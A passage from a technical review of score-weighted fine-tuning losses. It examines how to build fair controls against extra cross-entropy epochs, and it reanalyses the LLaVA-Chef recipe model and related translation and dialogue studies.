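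Much of the improvement came from less repetition, since the original models tend to get stuck in loops under greedy decoding. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLlama for 260 epochs, and its rate of repeated two-token sequences fell from 59% to 14%. Because hyperfitted models make very confident predictions, the researchers tested whether confidence alone explained the drop. They lowered the original model's temperature, a setting that sharpens its probabilities, until it was equally confident, and the repetition rate stayed at 60%. But temperature never changes which token is most likely, so this test could hardly have come out differently under greedy decoding. A more informative result is that the hyperfitted model's most likely token differed from the original's at 43% of steps.

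Carlsson and colleagues note that loops are less common in translation and summarization, so gains of this size may not carry over to the tasks where developers usually compute BLEU. Still, studies of ordinary fine-tuning also find that extra epochs matter. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and by the eighth had risen by 40–120% on the harder tasks. But output quality, as graded by another language model, held steady or improved through all eight.

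That grade is not independent of the training, because the researchers had refined the training examples until they passed the same grader. On IFEval, a test of following general instructions, the models often got worse. In one case, accuracy fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Whether the extra epochs look harmful can therefore depend on the measure.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) trained models on long worked solutions to problems, holding the number of training steps fixed and varying how often the examples repeated. After one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three mathematics and science benchmarks. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, it averaged 39%, although its validation loss was much worse. Accuracy rose partly because the models finished more of their answers within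 the length limit, 89% after 32 passes against 24% after one. Learning when to stop would also raise a BLEU score, because text that runs on past the reference lowers precision.

More epochs can also do harm. In the same study, the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 29.1% with 8 epochs but only 12.4% with 128. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports the lowest validation loss after the first of five epochs and serious overfitting by the fourth. One model was also trained for 200 epochs to see whether it would suddenly start to generalize, but it did not. In *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics scores leveled off at around 8 epochs, while its scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at 2 to 4 and then fell.

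Other results fit neither pattern neatly. Most of the models in *MeMo* (2026), which store a collection of documents in a network's parameters, reached their highest accuracy after two epochs and changed little afterwards. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a model learning household tasks in a text-based simulation could keep improving long after its validation loss had reached its minimum, though a few late checkpoints were suddenly much worse. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), extra epochs raise scores after fine-tuning but reduce how much reinforcement learning can then improve the model.

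Because the results vary this much, nobody can estimate $Q_{\text{plain}} - Q_{\text{start}}$ from other people's experiments or from validation loss, so the developer has to run the control.

### What the runs must have in common

Both runs should start from the same parameters, and either both should load the optimizer's running averages from the checkpoint or both should reset them. They should also see the same batches in the same order, because even a small change in order can affect the result. When Carlsson and colleagues repeated their training on Llama 3.1 after swapping two of the 2,000 passages, the two models' top predictions differed about 30% of the time. Fixing the order removes one difference between the runs, but because training is so sensitive, a single pair of runs is still weak evidence.

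The learning-rate schedule is easier to get wrong. Most runs warm up briefly and then lower the learning rate towards zero. If the extra stage raises it again, this restart alone can change the model considerably, so the control needs the same restart. A control that continues at the first stage's tiny final rate will barely change, and the weighted run will beat it for reasons unrelated to the score.

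A related mistake is to take the control from partway through a longer run. Suppose a developer schedules a plain run for eight epochs and uses its checkpoint from epoch two as the control for a two-epoch weighted run. The weighted run has finished lowering its learning rate, but the control has hardly begun to. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found comparisons of this kind in several papers that claimed faster training. When they gave plain training a schedule that ended at the time limit, the advantage of the supposedly faster methods mostly disappeared.

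O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect of the learning-rate schedule by training the same model on the same data for eight epochs, once with a constant rate and once with a decaying one. Validation loss was nearly the same, 0.13 and 0.14, but accuracy on IFEval was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the decaying one. They compared only one pair of runs, but the accuracy gap is larger than most effects claimed for a loss function.

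The learning rate needs to be tuned equally for both models. If the developer tries six learning rates for the weighted loss and keeps the default for the control, the extra tuning favors the weighted loss. Both models also need the same decoding method, beam width, length penalty and maximum length. It helps to report average output length and the share of outputs that end on their own, since the extra training may have changed these.

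Finally, both runs need the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint. If the developer chooses the control's checkpoint by lowest validation loss but the weighted run's by highest BLEU, the results could differ just because of the rule, even if both runs used the same training loss. In the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, choosing by validation loss would have stopped training at about two epochs, while the graded quality of the text was as good or better at eight. Validation loss and output quality sometimes favor the same checkpoint. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of models that write code, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best at solving problems.

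Choosing the best checkpoint by validation score also overestimates its quality more when there are more checkpoints to choose from. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 BLEU, the best will look about 0.8 points better than it is, on average. With two checkpoints, the expected overestimate is 0.3. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set removes this bias. The simplest rule is to decide on the length of training in advance and use the last checkpoint of each run.

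If the checkpoint is chosen by BLEU, then BLEU is no longer a held-out metric for either run, even the control, which never trained on it.

### Equal steps, equal examples or equal time

Matching the runs by training steps tests whether a step with the weighted loss improves the model more than a plain step. If both runs use the same batches, they are also matched by examples. But if the code skips examples with zero weight and fills the batch with others, the weighted run goes through more of the data in the same number of steps.

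Epoch counts alone don't describe a training budget, because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, models trained on half as many problems needed more epochs to reach their lowest validation loss. Step counts alone aren't enough either. In the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, the same number of steps produced very different models because the examples repeated more often in some runs. A good control keeps both the dataset and the number of steps fixed.

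Developers who pay for the training may care more about computing time. Suppose a plain step takes one second, and generating and scoring free-running output adds two more. Two weighted epochs then take as long as six plain ones, so the time-matched control may train for up to six epochs. Six epochs might overfit, so the developer should also try shorter plain runs, each with a schedule that ends when the run ends, and choose among the runs using validation data.

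Running time on a shared computing cluster varies from day to day and machine to machine, so Kaddour and colleagues measured how long one step of each method takes on a fixed reference machine and multiplied this by the number of steps. They advise against counting arithmetic operations because such a count ignores delays such as waiting for memory. Generating text one token at a time involves a lot of this waiting.

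Their results include a rough precedent for weighting by difficulty. Selective backprop is a method that computes the loss on a large set of examples and then trains mostly on those with the highest loss. They used it to train BERT models from scratch and compared these with plainly trained ones on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

| Training time | Plain training | Selective backprop |
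|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.9 |

Selective backprop spends part of its time choosing examples, and plain training did better at every training budget. When Kaddour and colleagues ignored the selection time, plain training still did as well. These experiments used BERT, which doesn't generate text, and selective backprop uses the loss rather than BLEU, so the results only suggest that focusing on hard examples may not be worth the extra time.

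A weighted run can beat an unweighted one after the same number of steps but lose to it when both train for the same amount of time. This would mean the score carries useful information but takes too long to compute. Teacher-forced scores, or scores computed once per epoch, might then be worth trying.

The length of training matters under either kind of matching. Byrd and Lipton found that the influence of example weights fades as training goes on, so a result after two epochs may not hold after ten. Repeating the comparison at a second training length is an easy way to check.

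### Testing whether the score itself matters

Beating the continued cross-entropy run shows that the weighting did something, but the scores may not be the reason. Any uneven set of weights makes the gradient noisier, and noise can sometimes help a model that would otherwise overfit. Raw scores also change the size of the gradient. A developer can separate these explanations by adding runs that keep some properties of the weights and destroy others:

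| Extra run | What it keeps | What it rules out if the real weights do better |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight, equal to the average raw score | The average size of the loss | A gain from smaller or larger gradients |
| Shuffled weights | The average and spread of the weights | A gain from uneven weighting alone |
| Reversed weights | The spread, and a link to the score | A gain from any weighting by score, whichever way it runs |

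The constant weight matters only if the code doesn't normalize the weights. With normalization, every constant becomes 1, and the run should match the continued cross-entropy run apart from small rounding differences. Comparing the two runs is therefore a quick test for bugs.

Shuffling is the most informative of these controls. In each batch, the code computes the scores and then assigns them to the examples at random. The set of weights and the effective sample size stay the same, but an example's weight no longer depends on how well the model did on it. If this run does as well as the real one, random weights would have worked as well as the BLEU scores. Shuffling within a batch does nothing when the batch holds one example, so if each batch holds only a few, the code must shuffle across several batches.

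A stricter version shuffles weights only among examples of similar length. BLEU scores tend to vary with text length, so the real weights may work only because they favor short or long examples. Shuffling among examples with similar cross-entropy loss is stricter still, because it tests whether the score provides useful information beyond the loss already computed. If the real weights don't beat these shuffled ones, the developer can skip generating text and base the weights on the loss.

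For the reversed run, it is better to reverse the ranking of the scores than to replace $s$ with $1-s$. On a hard task, the $1-s$ weights are almost equal, so if they did worse than the real weights, that would show little about whether the direction of the weighting matters. With the ranking reversed, if the scores run from 0.05 to 0.30, the example scoring 0.05 gets a weight of 0.30 and the one scoring 0.30 gets 0.05. If both directions beat plain cross-entropy by a similar amount, the usual explanations, that the model learns from good examples or concentrates on hard ones, can't account for the gain.

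These controls come more from reasoning about experimental design than from established practice with score-weighted losses, although researchers have similarly used constant and random rewards to test reinforcement learning with BLEU. If only one extra run is possible, the shuffled weights are the best choice.

### Seeds, test items and the size of the gain

Chance affects both the training and the test set, and each needs its own check. The random seed, the number that initializes the software's random choices, determines details such as the order of the data. Training each arm with several seeds shows how much the result varies from run to run. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, the plain BERT models averaged 58.6 on one group of tasks after 24 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across three seeds. Four methods meant to speed up training averaged between 58.4 and 58.7, so with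 only one seed each, any of the five could have scored highest.

Suppose a developer trains five pairs of runs, with each pair sharing a seed, and the weighted runs beat the plain ones by 0.6, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 BLEU. The average gain $\bar d$ is 0.3 and the standard deviation $s_d$ of the five differences is 0.26. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.3 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.26}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.3 \pm 0.33$$

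where 2.78 is the value of $t$ for five pairs. The interval runs from just below zero to 0.63, so these runs can't quite exclude that the weight does nothing. If all five pairs start from one checkpoint, the interval also says nothing about other checkpoints. A general claim about the loss needs several of those.

The paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference in BLEU between the two models depends on which items are in the test set. The program draws a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It adds up the n-gram matches again for this new set, computes BLEU for both models, and records the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Hard items lower both scores, so using the same items for both models cancels much of their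 effect on the difference.

A bootstrap on two trained models can show that one beats the other on this kind of text, but not that the loss caused the difference, because another seed might reverse it. To account for chance in both the seeds and the test items, the program can draw both at random in each repetition.

Small test sets often miss real gains. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a typical translation test set of about 2,000 sentences gives a 75% chance of detecting a true improvement of one BLEU point. A developer who finds no significant difference on 200 recipes has learned very little. But with a large enough test set, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

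So it is also worth asking whether people would notice the difference. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared automatic scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of BLEU difference, they estimated how often people preferred the system with the higher score:

| Difference in BLEU | Estimated agreement with people |
|---|---|
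| 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.78 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

No difference in BLEU reached 90% agreement in this estimate. In the invented example, the improving model's before-and-after gain of 1.9 points would correspond to about 76% agreement. The weight's actual effect of 0.3 points would correspond to agreement only slightly above 50%.

BLEU is more reliable for comparing closely related systems, such as a baseline and an improved version by the same developers. Kocmi and colleagues found that a two-point BLEU gain agreed with people about 90% of the time for such systems, compared with about 55% for unrelated ones. Two runs from one checkpoint are about as closely related as systems get. But Kocmi and colleagues also warn that evaluating with the metric used in training can inflate the results, which applies when BLEU sets the weights. A gain on a metric not used in training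 is more convincing. In their data, the neural metric CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, agreed with people more often than BLEU did.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that when two summarization systems differ by less than 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the score barely correlates with human rankings. Papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on a popular set of news articles. There seem to be no comparable thresholds for recipes or dialogue, so a developer working on those should have people compare a sample of outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

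### A minimal protocol

The following setup needs three training runs per seed. With five seeds, that makes 15 runs, which is affordable for most fine-tuning jobs.

| Part of the experiment | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Models to compare | The starting checkpoint, a continued cross-entropy run, a score-weighted run and a run with shuffled weights |
| Starting point | The same parameters and optimizer state for all runs |
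| Training | The same data, batch order, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, including any restart |
| Tuning | The same number of settings tried for each loss |
| Computing cost | Time per step, including generation and scoring; a longer plain run if the claim is about efficiency |
| Final checkpoint | The last one, or the best on one validation measure chosen in advance for all runs |
| Decoding | Identical settings, with output lengths reported |
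| Repetition | Three seeds at the very least, preferably five or more |
| Test set | Around 2,000 items or more, unused in training and tuning |
| Metrics | The score used in the weight and at least one held-out metric |
| Main result | Score-weighted run minus continued cross-entropy run, with a confidence interval that covers seeds and test items |

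## The recipe-model experiment that tested the penalty against two more epochs

The closest published test of the score-weighted loss comes from LLaVA-Chef, a recipe model whose last training stage scales the loss by BLEU and ROUGE-L. Mohbat and Zaki (2024) also continued training the same checkpoint with the plain loss, which separates the effect of the weight from that of the extra epochs. Longer training accounts for most of the improvement on some metrics and almost none on others.

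### Four stages of training

LLaVA-Chef writes the cooking steps for a dish from its title, its ingredients, a photo, or a combination of these. It started as LLaVA, an open language model that accepts images as well as text. Mohbat and Zaki adapted it with Recipe1M, a collection of more than a million recipes from cooking websites. The training part of Recipe1M holds 720,639 recipes, according to *KERL*, a later paper on recommending recipes (Mohbat and Zaki, 2025).

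The training had four stages of two epochs each. The first stage adjusted how the model converts food photos into input for its language part. The second fine-tuned the model on recipes, and the third did the same with a much wider range of prompts, which asked for a recipe by title, ingredients, or both. The model after the third stage is called S2.

Mohbat and Zaki then trained two models from S2 for two more epochs each. S22 used plain cross-entropy, while S3, which became the finished LLaVA-Chef, used cross-entropy multiplied by a weight computed from BLEU and ROUGE-L. S22 is therefore the continued cross-entropy run to compare with S3, though their computing times differ because only S3 needed scores during training.

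### Splitting the gains

Mohbat and Zaki scored all three models on 1,000 test recipes. The last three columns split the improvement from S2 to S3 into the part that plain training achieved and the part that the weight added:

| Metric | S2 | S22 (plain) | S3 (weighted) | S22 minus S2 | S3 minus S22 | Plain training's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.337 | 0.372 | 0.366 | +0.035 | −0.006 | 121% |
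| BLEU-4 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.090 | +0.002 | +0.010 | 17% |
| SacreBLEU | 0.124 | 0.158 | 0.170 | +0.034 | +0.012 | 74% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.221 | 0.227 | 0.240 | +0.006 | +0.013 | 32% |
| CIDEr | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.242 | +0.002 | +0.051 | 4% |

S3 scored 4.6 points higher than S2 on SacreBLEU. S22 gained 3.4 of those points without the penalty, which leaves 1.2 to credit to the penalty. On BLEU-1, which counts only single words, S3 did slightly worse than S22. But on CIDEr, S3 scored 27% higher than S22, while the two extra epochs without the penalty barely changed the score.

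The smaller shares are rough because the published scores have only three decimal places. A reported change of 0.002 could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003, so plain training's share of the BLEU-4 gain could be anywhere from 8% to 25%.

A bigger puzzle is that BLEU-4 and SacreBLEU differ so much, since they are versions of the same score and should roughly agree. Two plain epochs raised SacreBLEU by 27% but BLEU-4 by less than 3%. In *KERL*, Mohbat and Zaki compute BLEU-4 with a toolkit for image captions and SacreBLEU with Post's program. The two programs split text into words differently, but in Post's tests word splitting changed scores by at most 1.8 points, and the two scores for S3 are 8 points apart. The cause might be that the programs treat capital letters or line breaks differently, or that one averages over single recipes while the other adds up matches across all of them. Until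 the cause is known, 74% and 17% are best treated as conflicting estimates of nearly the same quantity.

Mohbat and Zaki state that the difference in performance directly reflects their penalty. That is a reasonable explanation of the gap between S3 and S22, if that gap isn't due to chance. It would be wrong for the gap between S3 and S2, because most of that gap disappears on SacreBLEU when S3 is compared with the control instead.

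Most of LLaVA-Chef's advantage over the original LLaVA also came before the penalty was added. *KERL* reports a ROUGE-L of 0.184 and a CIDEr of 0.041 for the original model. If those scores come from the same test recipes, the first three stages account for about two thirds of the rise in ROUGE-L and three quarters of the rise in CIDEr, and the penalty accounts for roughly a quarter of each.

### How far to trust the remaining difference

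CIDEr is the best evidence that the penalty did something useful, because it rose more than any other metric even though it wasn't used to compute the weight. BLEU and ROUGE-L are weaker evidence because they were used to compute it. If the weight had merely taught the model to match those two scores, they should have risen the most.

But CIDEr isn't very independent of them, because it also counts shared n-grams. A model that matches more four-word phrases will tend to score higher on all three. Since CIDEr discounts common phrases such as "preheat the oven to", its rise may mean that S3 picked up more phrases specific to the dish.

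It may also reflect the length of the recipes. The caption toolkit that Mohbat and Zaki link for BLEU includes a version of CIDEr that multiplies each comparison by

$$e^{-d^2/72}$$

where $d$ is the difference in length between the output and the reference, in words. This suits captions of about ten words. For a recipe of a hundred words it is brutal: an output 10 words too long keeps 25% of its score, and one 20 words too long keeps 0.4%.

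Something like this seems to have affected the published numbers. In *KERL*, the language model Phi-3, without any recipe training, scores a ROUGE-1 of 0.298 from a list of ingredients. LLaMA, an older model, scores nearly the same ROUGE-1, 0.293, from titles and ingredients, but its CIDEr is ten times as high, 0.031 against 0.003. If LLaVA-Chef's scores also come from this version, S3 could have raised its CIDEr a lot just by writing recipes closer to the usual length. Comparing the output lengths of S22 and S3 would test this.

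Chance is harder to rule out. Mohbat and Zaki report no repeated runs or significance test, so the comparison is between one S22 and one S3, and another random seed might have changed the gap or even reversed it. CIDEr stayed almost constant between S2 and S22, which suggests that it varies little from one checkpoint to the next, but two checkpoints from a single line of training are weak evidence for that.

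Readers might not notice the 1.2-point BLEU gain over the control, even if it is real. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that human preferences agree with a difference of that size between translation systems about two-thirds of the time. The before-and-after gain of 4.6 points is beyond the last row of their table, where agreement is more than 85%. Nobody has made such estimates for recipes, but the contrast shows how much more impressive the result looks without the control.

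Mohbat and Zaki also tested LLaVA-Chef on a much larger set of 50,507 recipes, but they give no result for S22 there, so the weight's contribution can't be measured from those scores. Anyone who still has the S22 checkpoint could generate and score the missing results without any new training. A bootstrap over 50,507 recipes would remove nearly all the uncertainty from the choice of test recipes, but none from the seed.

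Even a reliable gap between S3 and S22 wouldn't show that the scores themselves did the work, because the study has no run with constant or shuffled weights. With S2's test scores, the printed formula gives

$$1.01 \times 0.078 + 0.221 \approx 0.30$$

so the weight may have cut the typical gradient to less than a third, at least if the training code followed the formula and did not normalize. Under Adam most of that reduction wears off, but a gentler start to the last stage could still have helped. The description of the loss and the printed formula also disagree about whether good or bad outputs get the larger weight. The experiment therefore can't tell a developer which kind of example to emphasize.

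None of the metrics in the table would reliably catch a recipe with the wrong oven temperature, and Mohbat and Zaki report no human ratings. For a cook, the missing ratings matter more than the statistical gaps. A blind comparison of S22 and S3 on a few hundred dishes, with raters answering questions about quantities, times and missing ingredients, would be a better test of the penalty than a more precise CIDEr score.

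Perplexity could show whether the weighted loss made the model worse at predicting human recipes while it improved the overlap scores, but the reported values are too inconsistent to help. Mohbat and Zaki give S3's perplexity on the same 1,000 recipes as 2.4 in one table and 17.9 in another, which correspond to an average cross-entropy of about 0.9 and 2.9 per token.

*KERL* repeats the higher value, 17.90, for LLaVA-Chef with a photo, title and ingredients. It gives 2.43 with the photo and ingredients but no title, and 2.08 with the title alone. Extra information about a dish shouldn't make its recipe seven times as hard to predict. The same table appears to swap Phi-3's SacreBLEU and METEOR scores in one row, so a copying error is quite possible. The paper also defines perplexity in terms of text generated by the model. If Mohbat and Zaki computed it that way, a low value means only that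 the model assigns high probability to its own text.

### What later recipe models did

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison between S22 and S3. The closest work is the recipe model in *KERL*, by the same two researchers, which was trained much more simply. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, for two epochs on Phi-3-mini, a text-only model with 3.8 billion parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. They describe no score-based penalty for this model.

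| Metric | LLaVA-Chef (with penalty) | KERL's recipe model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.366 | 0.405 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.090 | 0.123 |
| SacreBLEU | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| CIDEr | 0.242 | 0.347 |

The new model's CIDEr is 0.105 higher, about twice the difference between S3 and S22. Changing the underlying model and training method seems to have mattered more than the penalty did. The new model might have scored even higher with a weighted loss, so this result isn't evidence against the penalty. Mohbat and Zaki attribute the change in method to newer base models and cheaper training, and they don't report that the penalty failed.

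Even the comparison between the two models is less reliable than it looks, because their scores may come from different recipes. LLaVA-Chef's scores in this table are identical to S3's scores on 1,000 recipes, whereas *KERL* describes its own test set as the filtered one of about 50,000. LLaVA-Chef also had the photo as an input, which the text-only model could not use.

Other food researchers have taken different lessons from LLaVA-Chef. *Food-R1* (2026) describes LLaVA-Chef as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, and adds a reinforcement learning stage to its own model. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) combines general metrics with recipe-specific ones, such as ingredient coverage, arguing that traditional metrics focus on overlap and so hinder creativity. Recipe-specific metrics would have been useful for evaluating S22 and S3, because they check something a cook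 cares about and were not used to calculate the weight.

### The same multiplication in other tasks

Papers fairly often multiply cross-entropy by a per-example weight, but the weight usually isn't based on a text metric. For instance, *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) bases it on the estimated medical severity of each case. Two studies use methods closer to LLaVA-Chef's, and both compare against an unweighted loss.

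The dialogue experiments by Tiwari and colleagues came first. They compared their loss, weighted by one minus a similarity score, with plain cross-entropy for three kinds of model on two sets of conversations, MultiWoz, which consists of requests such as hotel and train bookings, and PersonaChat, which consists of small talk. The weighted models had higher BLEU in all six comparisons, by between 0.02 and 1.62 points. Because BLEU was not part of the weight, this is better evidence than a BLEU gain from a BLEU-weighted loss. Other scores were less consistent. On PersonaChat, the language model GPT-2's ROUGE-1 fell from 18.7 to 17.6 with the weighted loss.

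Tiwari and colleagues also asked three researchers to rate the responses of the larger model, LLaMA 2, on a scale from 0 to 5, without telling them which model had written which. These are the results on MultiWoz:

| Loss | BLEU | Similarity to the reference (BERT) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 13.3 | 63.9 | 3.96 |
| Weighted by similarity to the reference | 14.9 | 64.6 | 3.97 |
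| Weighted by similarity to the reference and the conversation | 13.8 | 61.5 | 4.12 |

The loss that raised BLEU the most did not change the human ratings, and the loss that people liked best had the lowest similarity to the reference. With only 50 responses per model, the difference between 3.96 and 4.12 could easily be noise. The paper prints the second average as 41.2, so the 4.12 here is recalculated from the five separate ratings. The PersonaChat ratings can't resolve the question, because two of the losses have the same five ratings but different averages, which looks like a copying error.

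Unlike LLaVA-Chef's, this design has no extra stage. The researchers trained the pretrained models for three epochs with each loss, so longer training can't explain the gains. Whether a fourth plain epoch would have matched those gains is a separate question. It matters for anyone with a limited computing budget, because an epoch with the most elaborate loss took more than a quarter longer than a plain one, so three of them took nearly as long as four plain epochs.

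The more recent study has BLEU itself in the weight, but for a task that doesn't involve writing. Costache, Poesina and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Coreference Resolution via Cycle-Consistent Machine Translation*, trained models to find all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Few training texts exist for languages such as Romanian, so they had a language model translate annotated English documents and then translate the results back into English. The closer the second English version was to the original, the more weight the translated document got in training:

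$$w = s^p$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of the two English versions and $p$ sets how severely the loss penalizes a poor match. The experiment used $p = 3$ and measured $s$ with either BLEU or BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings. The score rates the training text rather than the model's output and stays fixed throughout training.

Accuracy, as an F1 score out of 100, came out as follows:

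| Language | No translated data | Translations, unweighted | Weighted by BLEU | Weighted by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 79.7 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| Hungarian | 86.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Romanian | 64.1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

BLEU weighting added much over the unweighted translations only in French. It added 0.3 points in Hungarian, 0.1 in Russian and nothing in Romanian, where the weighted and unweighted runs both scored 81.5. Costache and colleagues conclude that both scores bring visible gains in all four languages, but they compare them with a baseline trained without the translated data and report the unweighted runs in a different table. Against that baseline, BLEU weighting appears to add 17.4 points in Romanian, but the translated data produced the whole gain.

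French is also the language they tuned $p$ on, though they used validation data. The French training set mixes original French documents with translated ones, and only the translated ones get a weight below 1. Any such weight, even a constant one, shifts the balance towards the original documents. Part of the French gain may therefore come from that shift rather than from distinguishing good translations from bad ones. A run with a constant weight on all translations would show how much.

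In Romanian, where every training document is a translation, this explanation doesn't apply, and BERTScore still added 1.6 points. This is the study's clearest evidence that a quality score can carry useful information, although the gain could be due to chance because the study reports only one result per setting. BLEU may have been at a disadvantage here because BERTScores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Cubing a BERTScore of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.86, while cubing a BLEU score of 0.5 gives 0.13, so the same $p$ can reduce a document's weight slightly with one score and almost remove the document with the other.

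## Other losses on reference text compared with further cross-entropy

Several other losses also train a model on reference text with teacher forcing. None of them multiplies cross-entropy by BLEU, but some of the experiments include controls that LLaVA-Chef's lacked, such as repeated runs or a fixed total number of training steps. These experiments give a better estimate of how much changing the loss can add to further cross-entropy training, and they show that the gain can depend on the decoding method.

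### A smooth stand-in for BLEU

In 2017, Zhukov and colleagues gave BLEU a usable gradient by counting probabilities instead of words. If the model gives 350 a probability of 0.40 at some position and the reference contains 350, that position contributes 0.40 of a match. Raising the probability to 0.41 raises the count by 0.01. For single words, the expected number of matches at output position $i$ is at least

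$$\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{count}_{\text{reference}}(v)}{1+\sum_{k\neq i}p_k(v)}\right)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ at position $i$. The fraction reproduces BLEU's clipping. If the model is certain to write "the" seven times and the reference contains it twice, each position contributes 2/7 and the total is 2, just as in BLEU. The proof assumes that no word occurs twice in the reference, because it needs the fraction to be a convex function of the number of other copies in the output, and with a repeated word it isn't.

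Longer n-grams work the same way, with the product of several probabilities in place of one. The weak point is the last step, which combines the four n-gram lengths:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{BLEU}] \ \ge\ \prod_{n=1}^{4}\big(\mathbb{E}[p_n]\big)^{1/4} - 1$$

No precision exceeds 1, so the right side of the inequality is never above zero. BLEU is never below zero, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound on full BLEU. The product still rises smoothly as the model gives more probability to matching phrases, so it can serve as a loss, but only an experiment can show whether raising it raises BLEU.

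Unlike the score-weighted loss, this one counts a word that occurs anywhere in the reference, so training can raise the probability of a word that is not the next reference token.

Zhukov and colleagues tested the loss on small recurrent networks that translated German into English. They trained on two datasets, IWSLT'14 with 0.2 million sentence pairs and WMT'14 with 4.5 million. The 5 epochs that followed the shared cross-entropy training used cross-entropy again, the bound or, on the smaller dataset, REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that rewards the model's own translations for their BLEU. These are the average BLEU scores and standard deviations over eight runs:

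| Dataset and decoding | Cross-entropy | REINFORCE | Bound | Bound minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT'14, greedy | 26.60 ± 0.14 | 27.16 ± 0.18 | 27.83 ± 0.17 | +1.23 |
| IWSLT'14, beam of 5 | 27.56 ± 0.17 | 27.85 ± 0.11 | 28.10 ± 0.17 | +0.54 |
| WMT'14, greedy | 17.12 ± 0.20 | | 18.65 ± 0.13 | +1.53 |
| WMT'14, beam of 5 | 19.23 ± 0.19 | | 19.03 ± 0.15 | −0.20 |

With eight runs, each difference has a standard error of a little under 0.1, so the first three gains are too large to be due to chance. Longer training doesn't explain them either, because the cross-entropy models were trained for the same five extra epochs.

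But the gain halves under beam search on the smaller dataset and turns into a slight loss on the larger one. Beam search adds 0.96 and 2.11 points to the cross-entropy models and only 0.27 and 0.38 to the models trained on the bound. The cross-entropy models evidently already gave high probability to better translations that greedy decoding missed. Training on the bound seems to have shifted probability so that greedy decoding finds them, which is useful, but a beam of five also finds them without a new loss.

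The WMT'14 result gives a developer who already uses beam search a reason to keep the existing loss. One who needs greedy decoding for speed would gain a point and a half. Taken alone, the greedy results show a clear improvement on both datasets. Zhukov and colleagues note that the margin shrinks with beam search and suggest building beam search into the training.

The only metric was BLEU, which was also the training score, so even the gains under greedy decoding may overstate how much the translations improved. REINFORCE also ran at a tenth of the learning rate of the other two methods, so we can't tell from the table which of the two BLEU-based methods is better in general.

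### Training on BERTScore

Unlike BLEU, BERTScore can recognize a paraphrase. Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021), in *BERTTune*, used it as a training loss for translation. The obstacle is again the discrete choice of words. Their solution is a soft prediction: at each position, they average the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities,

$$\bar{e}_j = \sum_{v} p_j(v)\, e(v)$$

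and feed these averages to the pretrained language model that computes BERTScore. Everything in this calculation has a gradient, so the translation model can learn from the score while the scoring model stays frozen.

If "bake" and "cook" each have a probability of 0.5, the average is an embedding that belongs to neither. To get closer to real words, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues also tried sparsemax, which can set small probabilities to exactly zero, and Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise and then puts nearly all the weight on one word. These are the changes in BLEU from the baseline, averaged over three runs with a beam of five:

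| Soft prediction | German–English | Chinese–English | English–Turkish | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.13 | −0.44 |
| Sparsemax | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | +0.36 | +0.11 | +0.58 | +0.16 |

The best of the twelve attempts gained 0.58 points, and half of them lowered BLEU. But Gumbel-Softmax improved all four language pairs on a metric it was not trained to optimize.

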